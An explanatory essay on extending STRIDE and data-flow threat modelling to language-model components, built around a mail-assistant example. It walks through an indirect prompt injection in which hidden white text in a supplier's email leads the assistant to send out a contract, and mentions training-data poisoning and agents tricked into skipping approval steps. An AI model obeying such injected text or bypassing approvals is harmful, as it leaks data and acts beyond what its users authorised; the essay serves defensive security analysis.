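# Can STRIDE and Data-Flow Threat Modelling Be Extended to Machine-Learning Components?

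## How threat modelling with diagrams and STRIDE works

Threat modelling is a structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong with its security and what to do about it. Engineers do it on paper or at a whiteboard, preferably before the system is built, because a drawing is easier to change than finished software. In the best-known version, which comes from Microsoft, they draw the system as a data-flow diagram showing its parts and the data that moves between them. They then check each part against six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

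Microsoft's engineers developed this method for components that programmers had written as code. Companies now also build large language models into their products. A language model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. How far the method extends to learned components depends on what it does at each step.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, uses the diagram to distinguish threat modelling from risk analysis. A threat model always refers to components of one particular system, whereas one can discuss the risks of a wedding without drawing the venue and the vendors. The guide also compares the diagram to a map, which is useful because it leaves things out.

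### The four questions

Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack was in charge of threat modelling in Microsoft's development process in the 2000s. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why he worded each question as he did.

- **What are we working on?** The answer is a description of the system, usually a picture. A data-flow diagram is the common choice, though state machines and message sequence diagrams also serve. Shostack avoids "building" because that word invites a team to reopen everything it has already finished.
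- **What can go wrong?** STRIDE belongs here, as one aid among several. Shostack keeps the question broad so that people without security training can answer it, and so that nobody loses an hour to the definition of "threat".
- **What are we going to do about it?** A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, transfer it to someone else or accept it.
- **Did we do a good job?** This began as a mechanical check: is there a diagram, and did we find some threats? It later came to include whether the team filed the threats as bugs, whether it fixed the problems and whether it would do the exercise again.

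Machine-learning papers use "threat model" in another sense, to mean the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A paper on fooling image classifiers might assume an attacker who knows every internal value of the classifier and can alter each pixel slightly. In the 2008 workshop paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack distinguishes the two senses by what engineers ask each other. "What's your threat model?" is a request for assumptions and requirements, while a request to see someone's threat model analysis is about a design. STRIDE is a tool for analysing designs, which requires some view of the attacker, whereas attacker assumptions can be listed without a design.

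### Where STRIDE comes from

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced STRIDE in *The threats to our products*, published in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. The paper was not publicly available for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, and later papers give STRIDE various dates. Even Shostack at first credited the wrong people in his 2008 paper and corrected himself in a footnote.

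Kohnfelder and Garg defined three terms that people still confuse. A threat is any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. They wanted every product team to go through the six STRIDE categories during design. They did not yet have a data-flow diagram or a table linking threats to types of system part. Instead, they noted which kinds of Microsoft product each category concerned. For instance, they thought elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications, which leave privileges to the operating system.

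The table came later and was based on some evidence. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard analysed vulnerabilities in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and in the files of Microsoft's response centre. Shostack reports that the kinds of threat clustered by type of part. That analysis remained unpublished, but the resulting technique, "STRIDE per element", became public in 2006. Howard and Steve Lipner's book *The Security Development Lifecycle* supplied trees of possible attacks for each combination of threat and part, and the magazine article *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explained the procedure. Shostack's 2014 textbook, *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, built on both. A second edition, due in January 2027, keeps a chapter on STRIDE and has a separate one on threats to language models, according to the contents list in Shostack + Associates' *Supplemental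 materials for Threat Modeling*.

Shostack wrote that the table covers the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organisations might extend or replace it. He did not claim that it applies universally, so a gap in its coverage of language models would not contradict its makers' claims.

### Drawing a mail assistant

A mail assistant that uses a language model might read an employee's mail, keep a memory and send replies. A data-flow diagram of this assistant needs four types of element, which Shostack defines briefly.

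An external entity is anything outside the control of the people who build the system. The mail assistant has two: the outside sender, who may be anyone with an e-mail address, and the employee. A process is running code, and there are three of these: the mail server, the assistant program and the language model. A data store holds data at rest, here the mailbox and the assistant's memory. A data flow is the movement of information between other elements, and the diagram has eleven:

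1. outside sender to mail server
2. mail server to mailbox
3. mailbox to assistant program
4. employee to assistant program
5. assistant program to language model
6. language model to assistant program
7. assistant program to memory
8. memory to assistant program
9. assistant program to mail server
10. mail server to outside sender
11. assistant program to employee

That makes 18 elements. Shostack put a typical diagram at Microsoft between 10 and 150, so the mail assistant is a small system.

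Hernan and colleagues give rules for checking a data-flow diagram. Data must not appear from nowhere or vanish, and it must pass through a process to get from a person to a data store. The first version of their example, a system that collects sales figures, failed because it had a database that nobody read. The customer had not mentioned the people who read the reports, but for security they were as much part of the system as the sales staff. The mail assistant passes because something writes to and reads from each of its two stores.

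The diagram still needs trust boundaries, which are dotted lines marking where the level of trust or privilege changes. One line separates the outside sender from everything the company runs, and another separates the employee from the software. Flows 1 and 10 cross the first line, and flows 4 and 11 cross the second. The other seven flows cross neither.

Hernan and colleagues considered whether to analyse a flow like those seven, between two parts of their sales system. They wrote that a strict theorist would skip it, since everything inside the trust boundary is trusted by definition, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. They decided to examine the inner flow too, but to spend most effort where outsiders have access. By that rule, the flow from the assistant program to the language model has low priority.

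### From the diagram to 61 candidate threats

Each of the six categories stands for the loss of one property that a secure system should have. The properties and meanings below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), which was published for Microsoft's developers. The examples are for the mail assistant.

| Threat | Property lost | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (S) | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A stranger sends mail under a supplier's name |
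| Tampering (T) | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An intruder edits a message in the mailbox |
| Repudiation (R) | Non-repudiation | Denying an action one performed | The employee denies having asked for a reply |
| Information disclosure (I) | Confidentiality | Showing information to someone without permission to see it | A colleague opens the memory file |
| Denial of service (D) | Availability | Stopping or degrading the service | A flood of mail blocks the assistant |
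| Elevation of privilege (E) | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A stranger runs commands on the mail server |

STRIDE per element then spares the analyst most of the brainstorming, because most types of element face only some of the six threats. Hernan and colleagues give all six to processes. Data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities get spoofing and repudiation. Presumably, data flows are exempt from elevation of privilege because something like a cable runs no code and so has no privileges to elevate. With a person outside the system, the designer can only ask who they are and whether they can later deny their actions. Repudiation also applies to data stores that hold logs, since someone who can delete the logs can deny what they did.

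| Element type | Threats that apply | Number in the mail assistant | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | S, R | 2 | 4 |
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 3 | 18 |
| Data store | T, I, D (R only for logs) | 2 | 6 |
| Data flow | T, I, D | 11 | 33 |
| Total | | 18 | 61 |

The total depends on convention. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, the appendix to his textbook, adds spoofing of a data flow, which would bring the mail assistant's total to 72 threats. He describes the addition as less tested and at odds with how people teach the method, and expects it to overlap with spoofing of a client or tampering with a flow. A real design would probably also keep a log of the replies it sends, which would add four threats for the new store and three for the flow that writes to it.

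Most of the 61 will turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a 2007 blog post by the engineer Larry Osterman, counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram but adds that many or most of them are not meaningful. For example, impersonating a caller makes no difference if the component answers every caller alike. The table only ensures that somebody considers each threat, and they must still work out whether it matters. Osterman also calls the threats permanent, meaning that those that apply to an element stay the same as long as the diagram is accurate and the design does not change.

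### One threat, from the table to a mitigation

Spoofing of the outside sender is a good threat to follow, because forged e-mail was already among the examples of spoofing in 1999. The table gives only a letter and a place, "S, outside sender". To work out an attack, the analyst can use a threat tree, a branching list of the ways in which a threat could come true. In Shostack's tree for this case, the attacker's goal is to pass for a legitimate client. Any one branch is enough to achieve it: stealing existing credentials, fooling someone with a false login screen, abusing the backup procedure for lost passwords, or exploiting weak or absent authentication. For e-mail, weak or absent authentication is the obvious candidate, since the basic mail protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line.

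The analyst now writes the threat down. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*, use records with a description, an assumption, a STRIDE category and a location in the diagram. Here the record might run:

- **Description:** a stranger sends a message under a supplier's address and asks for the current contract.
- **Assumption:** the mail server accepts the address as written.
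- **Category:** spoofing.
- **Location:** outside sender.

The assumption is the main part of a threat description to check. In one of Mbaka and Tuma's sample threats, an attacker without privileges submits code to a GitHub repository. They class this threat as bogus, though it sounds plausible, because the repository's owner can set protection rules that prevent it.

According to Shostack, Microsoft's training taught four responses to a threat, in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard mitigation, invent one with caution, or accept the risk under company policy. Redesigning the assistant to handle only internal mail would remove the threat but make the assistant much less useful. With a standard mitigation, the supplier's mail system signs each outgoing message cryptographically, and the company's server verifies the signature and rejects messages that fail. The team files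 the threat as a bug, builds the check, tests it with a forged message, and closes the bug once the server rejects that message. Someone who takes over the supplier's real account will still get through, but that attack is on another branch of the tree, with its own defences.

This method does not prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that parts which are each immune to a threat remain immune when combined into a system, and in their experience threats often appear only then. They also knew of no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

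### Language models and prompt injection

The diagram above shows the language model as a process, like the mail server. Judging whether that is right requires knowing roughly what happens inside and around the model.

A language model computes how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and gradually adjusts the very large number of numerical values used in the computation until its predictions improve. Further training on tasks and good answers, called instruction tuning, produces a model that carries out requests in ordinary language. To generate an answer, the software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is called sampling, and because it involves chance, the same request can produce different answers.

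For each answer, the model works only from its context, which is all the text it is given, whatever the source. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant program combines its standing instructions, the employee's request, some notes from memory and the messages, and passes the result to the model along flow 5. In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft describes the same process in its own products, where the software joins outside text to the user's instruction and submits the combination.

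A model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to have other effects. The assistant program lists the available actions in the context, such as "save a note" or "send a reply", along with how to request them. If the model's output contains a correctly formatted request, the program carries it out. A language model that can choose and carry out actions through a program in this way is called an agent, and the mail assistant is a simple one.

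Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though whoever wrote it had no authority to instruct the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user, such as an employee who types a request meant to override the company's standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, message or web page that the model processes for somebody else. Microsoft calls indirect injection one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives. A plain text file is enough to carry it. The attacker can hide the text from human readers by using white letters on a white background or non-printing characters.

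To attack the mail assistant this way, a supplier might write an ordinary message about delivery dates and add, in white text, a request that the assistant reply with the latest contract from the mailbox. The message enters by flow 1, goes into the mailbox by flow 2 and reaches the assistant program by flow 3 when the employee asks for a summary. Flow 5 carries it to the model together with everything else. If the model treats the white text as an instruction, it returns a request by flow 6 to find the contract and send a reply, and the reply leaves by flows 9 and 10. The signature check from the spoofing example does not stop this attack, because the message really does come from the supplier. Microsoft notes that a phishing message an assistant sends on a user's behalf likewise passes the usual checks against forgery, since it comes from that user's account.

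Microsoft points out that any text put into the context is meant to influence the output, and it counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. An injected sentence in white text that only makes the summary rhyme, for example, would not count.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Language models are usually learned, probabilistic black boxes driven by meaning. Each of these four properties makes threat modelling difficult in a different way, and other components have one without the rest, but writers on language-model security often treat the four as the same.

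A component is probabilistic if the same input can lead to different outputs. A program that spreads requests over several servers at random is probabilistic, even though a programmer wrote every line and anyone with the source can read it. Probabilistic components are difficult to test because an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Microsoft also divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions, lowers the chance of an attack, while a deterministic defence rules out a particular attack regardless of the model's output.

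A component is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data. A small decision tree that sorts mail by size and hour of arrival, fitted to last year's messages, is learned, even though it gives the same answer every time and can be printed on a page and followed. Because it matters where a learned component's data came from, the diagrams in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* include the sources of training data. One of them concerns Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users. Shostack doubts that the sketch is accurate in its details, but he wanted it to show that no step checked the quality of the data. The drawing of the mail assistant has no source of training data, because training happened before the system existed.

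A component is a black box to analysts who can observe its behaviour but cannot derive it from the internals. A compression library is neither learned nor random, but when a vendor ships one without source code, it is a black box to the customer, though not to the vendor. For language models, lack of access is only part of the problem. Anyone can download some models and inspect every numerical value in them, and still be unable to work out what the model will do with a given message. An analyst who asks what can go wrong can consult the mail server's specification and code, but has to experiment with the language model.

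"Semantically driven", the least familiar of the four terms, describes a component whose actions depend on what its input means and not only on its format. A scheduling program with hand-written rules that reads "move my three o'clock to Friday" and changes the calendar is semantically driven in a modest way, although it involves no training or chance. Most software defences work on format, checking length, file type, permitted characters or a signature. The white sentence in the supplier's message passes all such checks because it is correct English in a valid e-mail.

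The distinction matters when explaining prompt injection. Microsoft attributes indirect prompt injection to probabilistic language modelling, random generation and linguistic flexibility together, but these do not contribute equally. Injection is possible because the model acts on the meaning of text from strangers. Randomness affects how often it succeeds. An operator can remove nearly all the randomness by setting the software to choose the most likely token every time, and an injection that works will then work on almost every attempt. Because the model is a black box, it is hard to predict which wordings will work.

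Threat modellers have dealt before with something that acts on the meaning of what it reads, namely people, and phishing exploits this. Shostack wrote in 2008 that failing to model people leads to such attacks, and that how to help engineers model them well was an open problem. In the diagram, people are external entities, outside the system and beyond a trust boundary, but the language model in the mail assistant is a process inside the system, and the program around it can send mail in the employee's name.

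## What it would mean to keep the structure of the method

A team that wants to cover the language model in the mail assistant could add a row to the STRIDE table, give up data-flow diagrams, or do something in between. Writers on AI security use "extend" for very different amounts of change, so whether STRIDE can be extended depends on how much of it must be kept.

Keeping as much of the structure as possible has practical advantages. Microsoft designed the method for engineers with little security training. Shostack assumed in 2008 that most of its users at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. Microsoft had also advised engineers to "think like an attacker", which meant nothing to many of them. An extension that only specialists can carry out would no longer serve these engineers, even if it found more threats.

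### The five commitments

Each step of the procedure assumes something about the system. Microsoft's engineers relied on five such assumptions in their instructions but did not list them.

1. **Each part has one type.** Every item in the diagram belongs to exactly one of the four types, and the type alone determines which threats the team considers. The table of threats per element relies on this. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) still describes STRIDE as a mapping from diagram elements to threat categories.

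2. **Trust changes only at lines between parts.** Each element lies entirely on one side of a trust boundary, and everything inside it has the same level of trust. Shostack (2008), in slides for the ToorCon security conference, relies on this when he sets the minimum for a threat model, which is STRIDE for every element that touches a trust boundary. In the mail assistant, those are the two external entities, the mail server, the assistant program and the four flows that cross a line. Together they have 28 of the 61 candidate threats. The language model, the mailbox and the memory touch no boundary, so a team that did the minimum would skip them. The assumption is still in use. For *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), researchers defined eight trust boundaries in a healthcare system with a language model and took the flows within each to be secure because of mutual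 trust.

3. **Threats come from a fixed list.** The list exists before anyone draws the system. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), STRIDE determines the potential threats automatically once the team knows the elements. Only the six categories are fixed, however. Hernan and colleagues expected teams to add newly discovered attacks to the threat trees.

4. **A threat is open or closed.** Hernan and colleagues tell the team to continue until it can say that it has addressed every threat the table assigns to every element. A team can do so by mitigating the threat or by accepting the risk, but there are no degrees of "addressed". Closing a threat is a decision and proves nothing. They add that a team may never be able to prove a defence perfect, and that it should repeat the process until it is comfortable with the threats that remain.

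5. **The team draws the diagram once, and it stays true.** "Once" means once for each version of the design. Osterman of Microsoft called threats permanent on exactly this condition, and the slides by Shostack include a check that the diagram matches the final code. After that check, the team has no reason to return to the diagram until someone changes the design. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling, once again*, Osterman estimates that his own group did its threat modelling about every 18 months.

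### Five degrees of change

The smallest change is to reinterpret one of the six categories and leave the diagram and the table as they are, for example by counting injected text as tampering. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of programs that run language-model agents locally, goes slightly further and splits tampering in two, according to whether attacker-controlled data enters where the program assembles the model's context or where it launches tools. It separates the two because the data crosses different boundaries and different components handle the data in each case.

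Adding a category or an element type changes the table itself. The platform in *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE's six categories. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Mauri and Damiani extended STRIDE with AI-specific assets from data collection, model training and deployment. The drawing of the mail assistant does not show data collection or training.

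Annotating elements adds information for the analysis to use without changing the types or categories. In the mail assistant, the flow from the mailbox to the assistant program could carry the note "contains text by strangers". The idea is older than language models. In 2008, Shostack listed several open research problems, including how to record the purpose for which a program has validated some data. For example, a program may have checked that a packet is a valid network packet, but this doesn't justify trusting its contents for any other purpose. He wanted a language for such statements and tools that could use them.

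A team can also add a second analysis to the first. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts from a complete STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare assistant, then uses attack–defence trees to quantify the risk. These trees show the steps an attacker could combine and the defences that could stop them.

The largest change is to replace the data-flow diagram. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) proposes MAESTRO, which describes any agent system as seven layers and lists threats for each layer rather than for each element of a diagram.

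### A test for "structure kept"

The size of a change does not settle whether the method survives. A single new category that applied to every process would disturb more existing threat models than an elaborate annotation that only language models carry. A better test is to ask whether the extended method meets two conditions:

- **The old analysis returns.** For a diagram without learned components, the new method gives exactly the candidate threats that STRIDE per element gives.
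- **Threats still come from the diagram.** A finite procedure leads from the diagram, with any annotations, to the list of candidate threats.

"Finite" here means that the number of steps depends only on the diagram and on lists made beforehand, so the team knows when it has finished. STRIDE per element takes 61 look-ups for the mail assistant. The team needs judgement to decide which of them matter, and an extension need not change that.

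The old analysis should return because most of a product with a language model is ordinary software, which STRIDE already covers. Dandy reports in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, drawing on client work at Shostack's consultancy, that engineers lose interest in catalogues of AI threats when they keep finding threats they had already identified with STRIDE. Without the data-flow diagram, the team is back to brainstorming. Shostack wrote in 2007 that Microsoft used to ask people to brainstorm and found that they did much better with some structure.

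| Change | Does the old analysis return? | Do threats still come from the diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting a category | Yes, if the old meaning still holds for ordinary parts | Yes |
| Adding a category or element type | Yes, if it applies only to learned components | Yes |
| Annotating elements | Yes, if an element without notes keeps its old threats | Yes, if the team can write the notes from the design |
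| Adding a second analysis | Yes | Only if the second analysis also starts from the diagram |
| Replacing the diagram | Only if the new drawing reduces to the old one for ordinary software | Only in that case |

Automation complicates the condition about the diagram. *ASTRIDE* uses vision-language models to process an image of the diagram and a language model to reason about the result. This procedure ends, but two runs on the same diagram could give different lists, which cannot happen with a look-up table. Shostack criticised brainstorming partly because it lacked repeatability.

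Hernan and colleagues were less strict about diagrams than this test is. They allowed other representations as long as the team still divided the system into parts and showed that no part was susceptible to the relevant threats.

### Earlier extensions to privacy and cars

Analysts have adapted STRIDE to new subjects before. The test also works for those adaptations, with personal data or vehicle parts in place of learned components.

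LINDDUN, a method from KU Leuven for modelling privacy threats, keeps the data-flow diagram but replaces STRIDE's six categories. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* lists LINDDUN's seven threat types as linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Analysts still derive the threats from the diagram, but LINDDUN alone does not reproduce the STRIDE analysis. Someone who used only LINDDUN on the mail assistant would never consider a flood of mail that blocks it. Non-repudiation is also a property to protect in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN. For example, an employee who reports misconduct by e-mail may have reason to deny having sent the message. Huang concludes that teams must pair LINDDUN with other frameworks. A team that uses it alongside STRIDE on the same diagram meets both conditions.

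Shostack remarked in 2008 that "information disclosure by external entity" would describe some privacy issues well. Adding this threat would be a smaller change, with one more cross in the table and two more candidate threats for the mail assistant. Strictly speaking, it fails the test because systems without personal data would also get the extra threats, but a team could quickly strike those out.

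*Adapting Threat Modeling Methods for the Automotive Industry* (Karahasanovic, Kleberger and Almgren, 2017) extended STRIDE to cars while keeping the structure of the method. It used a Microsoft tool that generates threats from a diagram, with a template of vehicle parts from the security company NCC Group. To that template it added three elements for AUTOSAR, a software standard behind about 80% of cars produced. For the program that controls a car's interior lights, the tool listed 74 potential threats, with at least one in every STRIDE category, and 17 that did not apply. The researchers tested some of the threats on real hardware and reported that the tests confirmed them. Since they only added elements to the template, a diagram without those three gives the same threats as before. This is weak evidence about learned components, though, because the door sensors and lights in the example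 follow rules that programmers wrote.

Karahasanovic and colleagues also adapted Intel's TARA, which would fail the test, though nobody presents it as a form of STRIDE. TARA starts from libraries of attackers, their methods and the areas most exposed to them, which security experts compile from incident reports and other internal information. For cars, the researchers described 19 kinds of attacker and ranked the diagnostic port as the most exposed part. These results are useful, but other experts might fill the libraries differently, and they would have no diagram to check whether they had finished.

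### Where Microsoft, Shostack and Huang stand

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance from 2026, describes traditional threat modelling as a practice that evolved around deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs. AI systems, it continues, break many of those assumptions because of three characteristics:

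- **Nondeterminism.** The same input can produce different outputs, so a team has to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare but severe failures.
- **Instruction-following bias.** Developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which makes manipulation easier when a product mixes data with instructions.
- **System expansion through tools and memory.** Agents can call other services, store information and start workflows on their own, so failures can spread quickly from one component to the next.

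Nondeterminism makes it harder to call a threat open or closed. Instruction-following conflicts with the assumption that trust changes only at boundaries between components, and expansion makes it harder to keep the diagram accurate. Microsoft also wants teams to consider harms outside the usual scope of security, such as people relying on wrong answers. That would lengthen the list of threats even if the method worked perfectly for language models.

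Microsoft sometimes overstates the contrast with older practice. It writes that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, but Hernan and colleagues had told teams they might never be able to prove a defence perfect. It also calls the behaviour of AI systems "adaptive and evolving" because they learn from data, but the mail assistant's model was fully trained before the company installed it and does not change from one message to the next.

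Microsoft proposes a more conservative change than its account of the problem suggests. Its *Complete AI threat modeling* asks teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, which in effect means annotating their diagrams. It presents this as an extension of traditional practice. Neither document mentions STRIDE, so it is unclear what Microsoft would do with the six categories.

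Shostack is more confident that the old tools carry over. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he writes that we can "extend how we use structures like STRIDE" to assess what AI changes when a company trains a model. He first wants the team to establish whether it trains a model, operates one or calls someone else's, and whether it uses the model for attack, defence, business or software development. Each of the twelve combinations needs its own analysis. For instance, a company that calls another company's model has to consider what information it discloses with each call.

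His colleague Dandy argues that the four questions work for any software. She adds that nobody can threat model a language model in the same way as a database, because its boundaries are fuzzier and the attacks on it are new. The firm therefore offers PHANTOM-B, a short list of AI threats meant to complement STRIDE. Dandy's claim about the four questions is easy to accept, since they rely on none of the five commitments. But a team could ask what can go wrong and answer with MAESTRO, so the fact that the questions still work is not evidence that the table does.

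Ken Huang, who co-chairs working groups on AI safety at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sees the most need for something new. He compares six frameworks and finds gaps in all of them. He accepts STRIDE as a starting point but thinks it needs "significant augmentation" for agents. He finds that it omits problems such as unpredictable decisions, poisoned training data, collusion between agents and goals that diverge from what the developers intended.

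Some of these seem to be gaps in a particular diagram. If the team draws the training data as a data store, the existing table already includes tampering with it, and two agents that exchange messages are processes joined by data flows. One of Huang's examples, a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains, is harder to place. The team may find the corruption by using the table, but the harm comes from trades that the agent has permission to make. Huang compares the frameworks by their intended scope, and his comparison includes no trial in which analysts applied STRIDE to an agent and missed such threats.

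### The argument against extension

Microsoft and Huang both describe ways in which language models differ from ordinary software. To conclude from such differences that STRIDE will not work takes an argument, which in its simplest form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method is reliable only if a team can read a part's possible effects from its type, its flows and the trust boundaries around it.
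2. A language model's effects also depend on the meaning of its input, on its training and on chance, and the diagram omits all of these.
3. So the method is unreliable for language models.

Premise 1 sets a standard that STRIDE did not meet even for ordinary software. In the sales system that Hernan and colleagues analyse, one flow carries figures from the sales staff to the server. The team learns from the flow's type only that it faces tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The threat tree for tampering then leads the team to check whether time stamps or counters protect the flow against replay, in which someone resends a valid message. The team thereby finds an attack it had overlooked, in which a salesman submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. Whether he succeeds depends on whether the accounting system catches duplicates, which the team has to find out.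 The diagram contains neither the sales contest nor the accounting rules.

The type of a conventional software element does not show what its code will do either. The diagram shows a process as a circle whether or not its code uses a C copying function that lets an over-long input overwrite memory and run an attacker's code. Hernan and colleagues therefore told teams to look up known failures of the specific technology, since two data flows over different network protocols can have different security properties. Osterman at Microsoft wrote that the real work lies in analysing each threat in the table. If premise 1 were true, STRIDE would have been unreliable for the software it was made for, and the objection would have little to do with language models.

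The method has also always allowed for parts of a system that analysts cannot see into. External entities may be people, web services or other organisations' servers. Hernan and colleagues redrew the sales staff's side of their system as external entities because an attacker there is free to do anything. Analysts assume the worst of such a part and check whatever comes across the boundary, rather than trying to predict what the part will do.

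A defender of premise 1 could reply that this works only because the opaque parts are outside the system. A web service can send any data, but it has only the rights the team grants it. The mail assistant's language model is inside the system, and its output can send mail in the employee's name. This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower premise, that the team must be able either to find out what a part does or to assume the worst about it and still have a useful product. Assuming the worst about the language model would mean checking every reply it proposes, which might defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

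The drawing does not show meaning, training or chance, so premise 2 is true. But the drawing of the sales system also left out the sales contest, and the team still found the attack. An omission matters only if it causes a team to miss a threat or misjudge whether a defence works. Even then, the team might be able to supply what is missing with an annotation or a new element type, in which case the argument would count against STRIDE as it stands but not against extending it. Deciding this requires looking at particular cases, and the supplier's white text is a good first one. The table gives a team six candidate threats for the language model, and one of them would have to lead the team to that attack.

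## Whether a learned model can be one typed element in a diagram

The language model has six candidate threats because the team drew it as a process. Elevation of privilege is most likely to lead the team to the supplier's white text, because the text lets the supplier send mail from the employee's account. But a team checking an ordinary process for elevation of privilege looks for mistakes in the code, and the white text works without any. If the team examined the language model the way it examined the mail server, it might find nothing wrong and dismiss the threat.

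Process may be the wrong type for a learned model. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. If that is right, no single type covers all the threats the team needs to consider, and the first of the five commitments fails.

### Candidate types for the language model

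The obvious alternative is to draw the model as an external entity, as a company normally would when it calls another company's model over the internet and does not control it. The analysis then leaves out four of the model's six candidate threats, including denial of service. That omission matters because attackers can flood a model with requests. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, points out that this wastes expensive computing time.

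In return, the model now lies beyond a trust boundary that flows 5 and 6 cross. The total falls from 61 threats to 57, but Shostack's minimum, which covers only elements that touch a boundary, rises from 28 to 36. The white text also becomes easier to find, because whatever comes back along flow 6 is input from an untrusted party and the team has to ask what the assistant program will do with it. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* observes that failures in AI systems often occur where components join rather than inside a single one, which is a reason to look there.

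This choice depends on who runs the model. If the company runs the same model on its own servers, the model becomes a process, but the white text works as before.

A trained model also resembles a data store, since it can retain some of its training data. nccdavid gives the example of a model trained on poorly anonymised financial records, which might reconstruct them, and notes that organisations may protect a model less strictly than the records themselves. Tampering is also a threat, because an attacker who can write to the cloud folder that holds the training data can add examples that make the model misbehave whenever a particular input appears. Both threats would matter if the company had trained the assistant's model further on employees' old mail. However, a team that thinks of the model as a data store will ask who can read or change it, and has no reason to ask what it might do.

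Giving the model several types at once adds no new threat categories, because all six STRIDE categories already apply to a process. It does give some of them a second meaning. For a process, information disclosure might mean that the model includes the contents of one person's message in a reply to someone else, while for a data store it means that someone recovers the training data.

The team can show a model as both a process and stored data without giving any element two types. It draws the running model as a process that reads its weights, the numerical values set during training, from a data store. Ordinary software is also both, since a program is a file before it runs. Under Hernan and colleagues' rule that data must not appear from nowhere, the team must then add whoever supplied the weights to the diagram.

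| Model drawn as | Threats for the model | Total for the mail assistant | Easier to find | Easier to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 61 | Overloading the model | Leaked training data |
| External entity | S, R | 57 | Harmful requests in its output | Overloading or altering the model |
| Data store | T, I, D | 58 | Leaked or poisoned training data | Harmful actions |
| Process that reads a store of weights | S, T, R, I, D, E and T, I, D | 67, with the connecting flow but without the supplier | Overloading, leaked or poisoned training data | Instructions hidden in mail |

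nccdavid regards models as assets, controls and threat actors, yet concludes that they do not necessarily require new security practices, because they combine familiar kinds of system. As far as the letters go, the table supports this. But a language model drawn as a process looks the same as a program that nobody can persuade of anything.

### Replacing the agent with ordinary code

Bishop Fox tests whether this difference matters by replacing the agent with ordinary code and checking whether the threats change. Its example is an agent that buys the cheapest flights for employees on request. In the simple version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database, without making its own decisions or contacting outside services. Bishop Fox goes through the six STRIDE threats, such as the agent possibly having broader database access than it needs, and concludes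 that a standard process in the same place would not materially change them.

The threats stay the same only if the agent has no more access than the people whose text it reads. If the agent can read every profile and decides from the wording of a request which one to show, an employee might word a request so that it reveals a colleague's details. Ordinary code would check the employee's access rights instead.

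In the larger version, the agent also contacts airlines' booking systems and uses the company's approval process and travel policy. Bishop Fox lists threats to this version using MAESTRO, Huang's seven-layer framework, but doesn't repeat the step of substituting an ordinary program for the agent. Repeating it shows that only some of the threats are specific to the agent. A compromised software library, stolen access keys or too little computing power would harm an ordinary booking program just as much. A vendor could also fool that program by moving part of the price into fees to look cheapest.

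Other threats disappear when ordinary code replaces the agent. A vendor's website could return data containing an instruction to skip the approval steps. Ordinary code would read the price and flight number and ignore the instruction. Text planted in a company document could lead the agent to treat a trip as already approved. The agent might also book the right day in the wrong year because later flights cost less.

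All this is a practitioner's position, and no experiment supports it. The test also requires someone to imagine ordinary code that does the same job, which is easier for booking flights than for summarising mail. But even a crude substitute for the mail assistant's model, such as a program that displays the first two lines of each message, would not send the contract in response to the white text, so the threats do change for the mail assistant.

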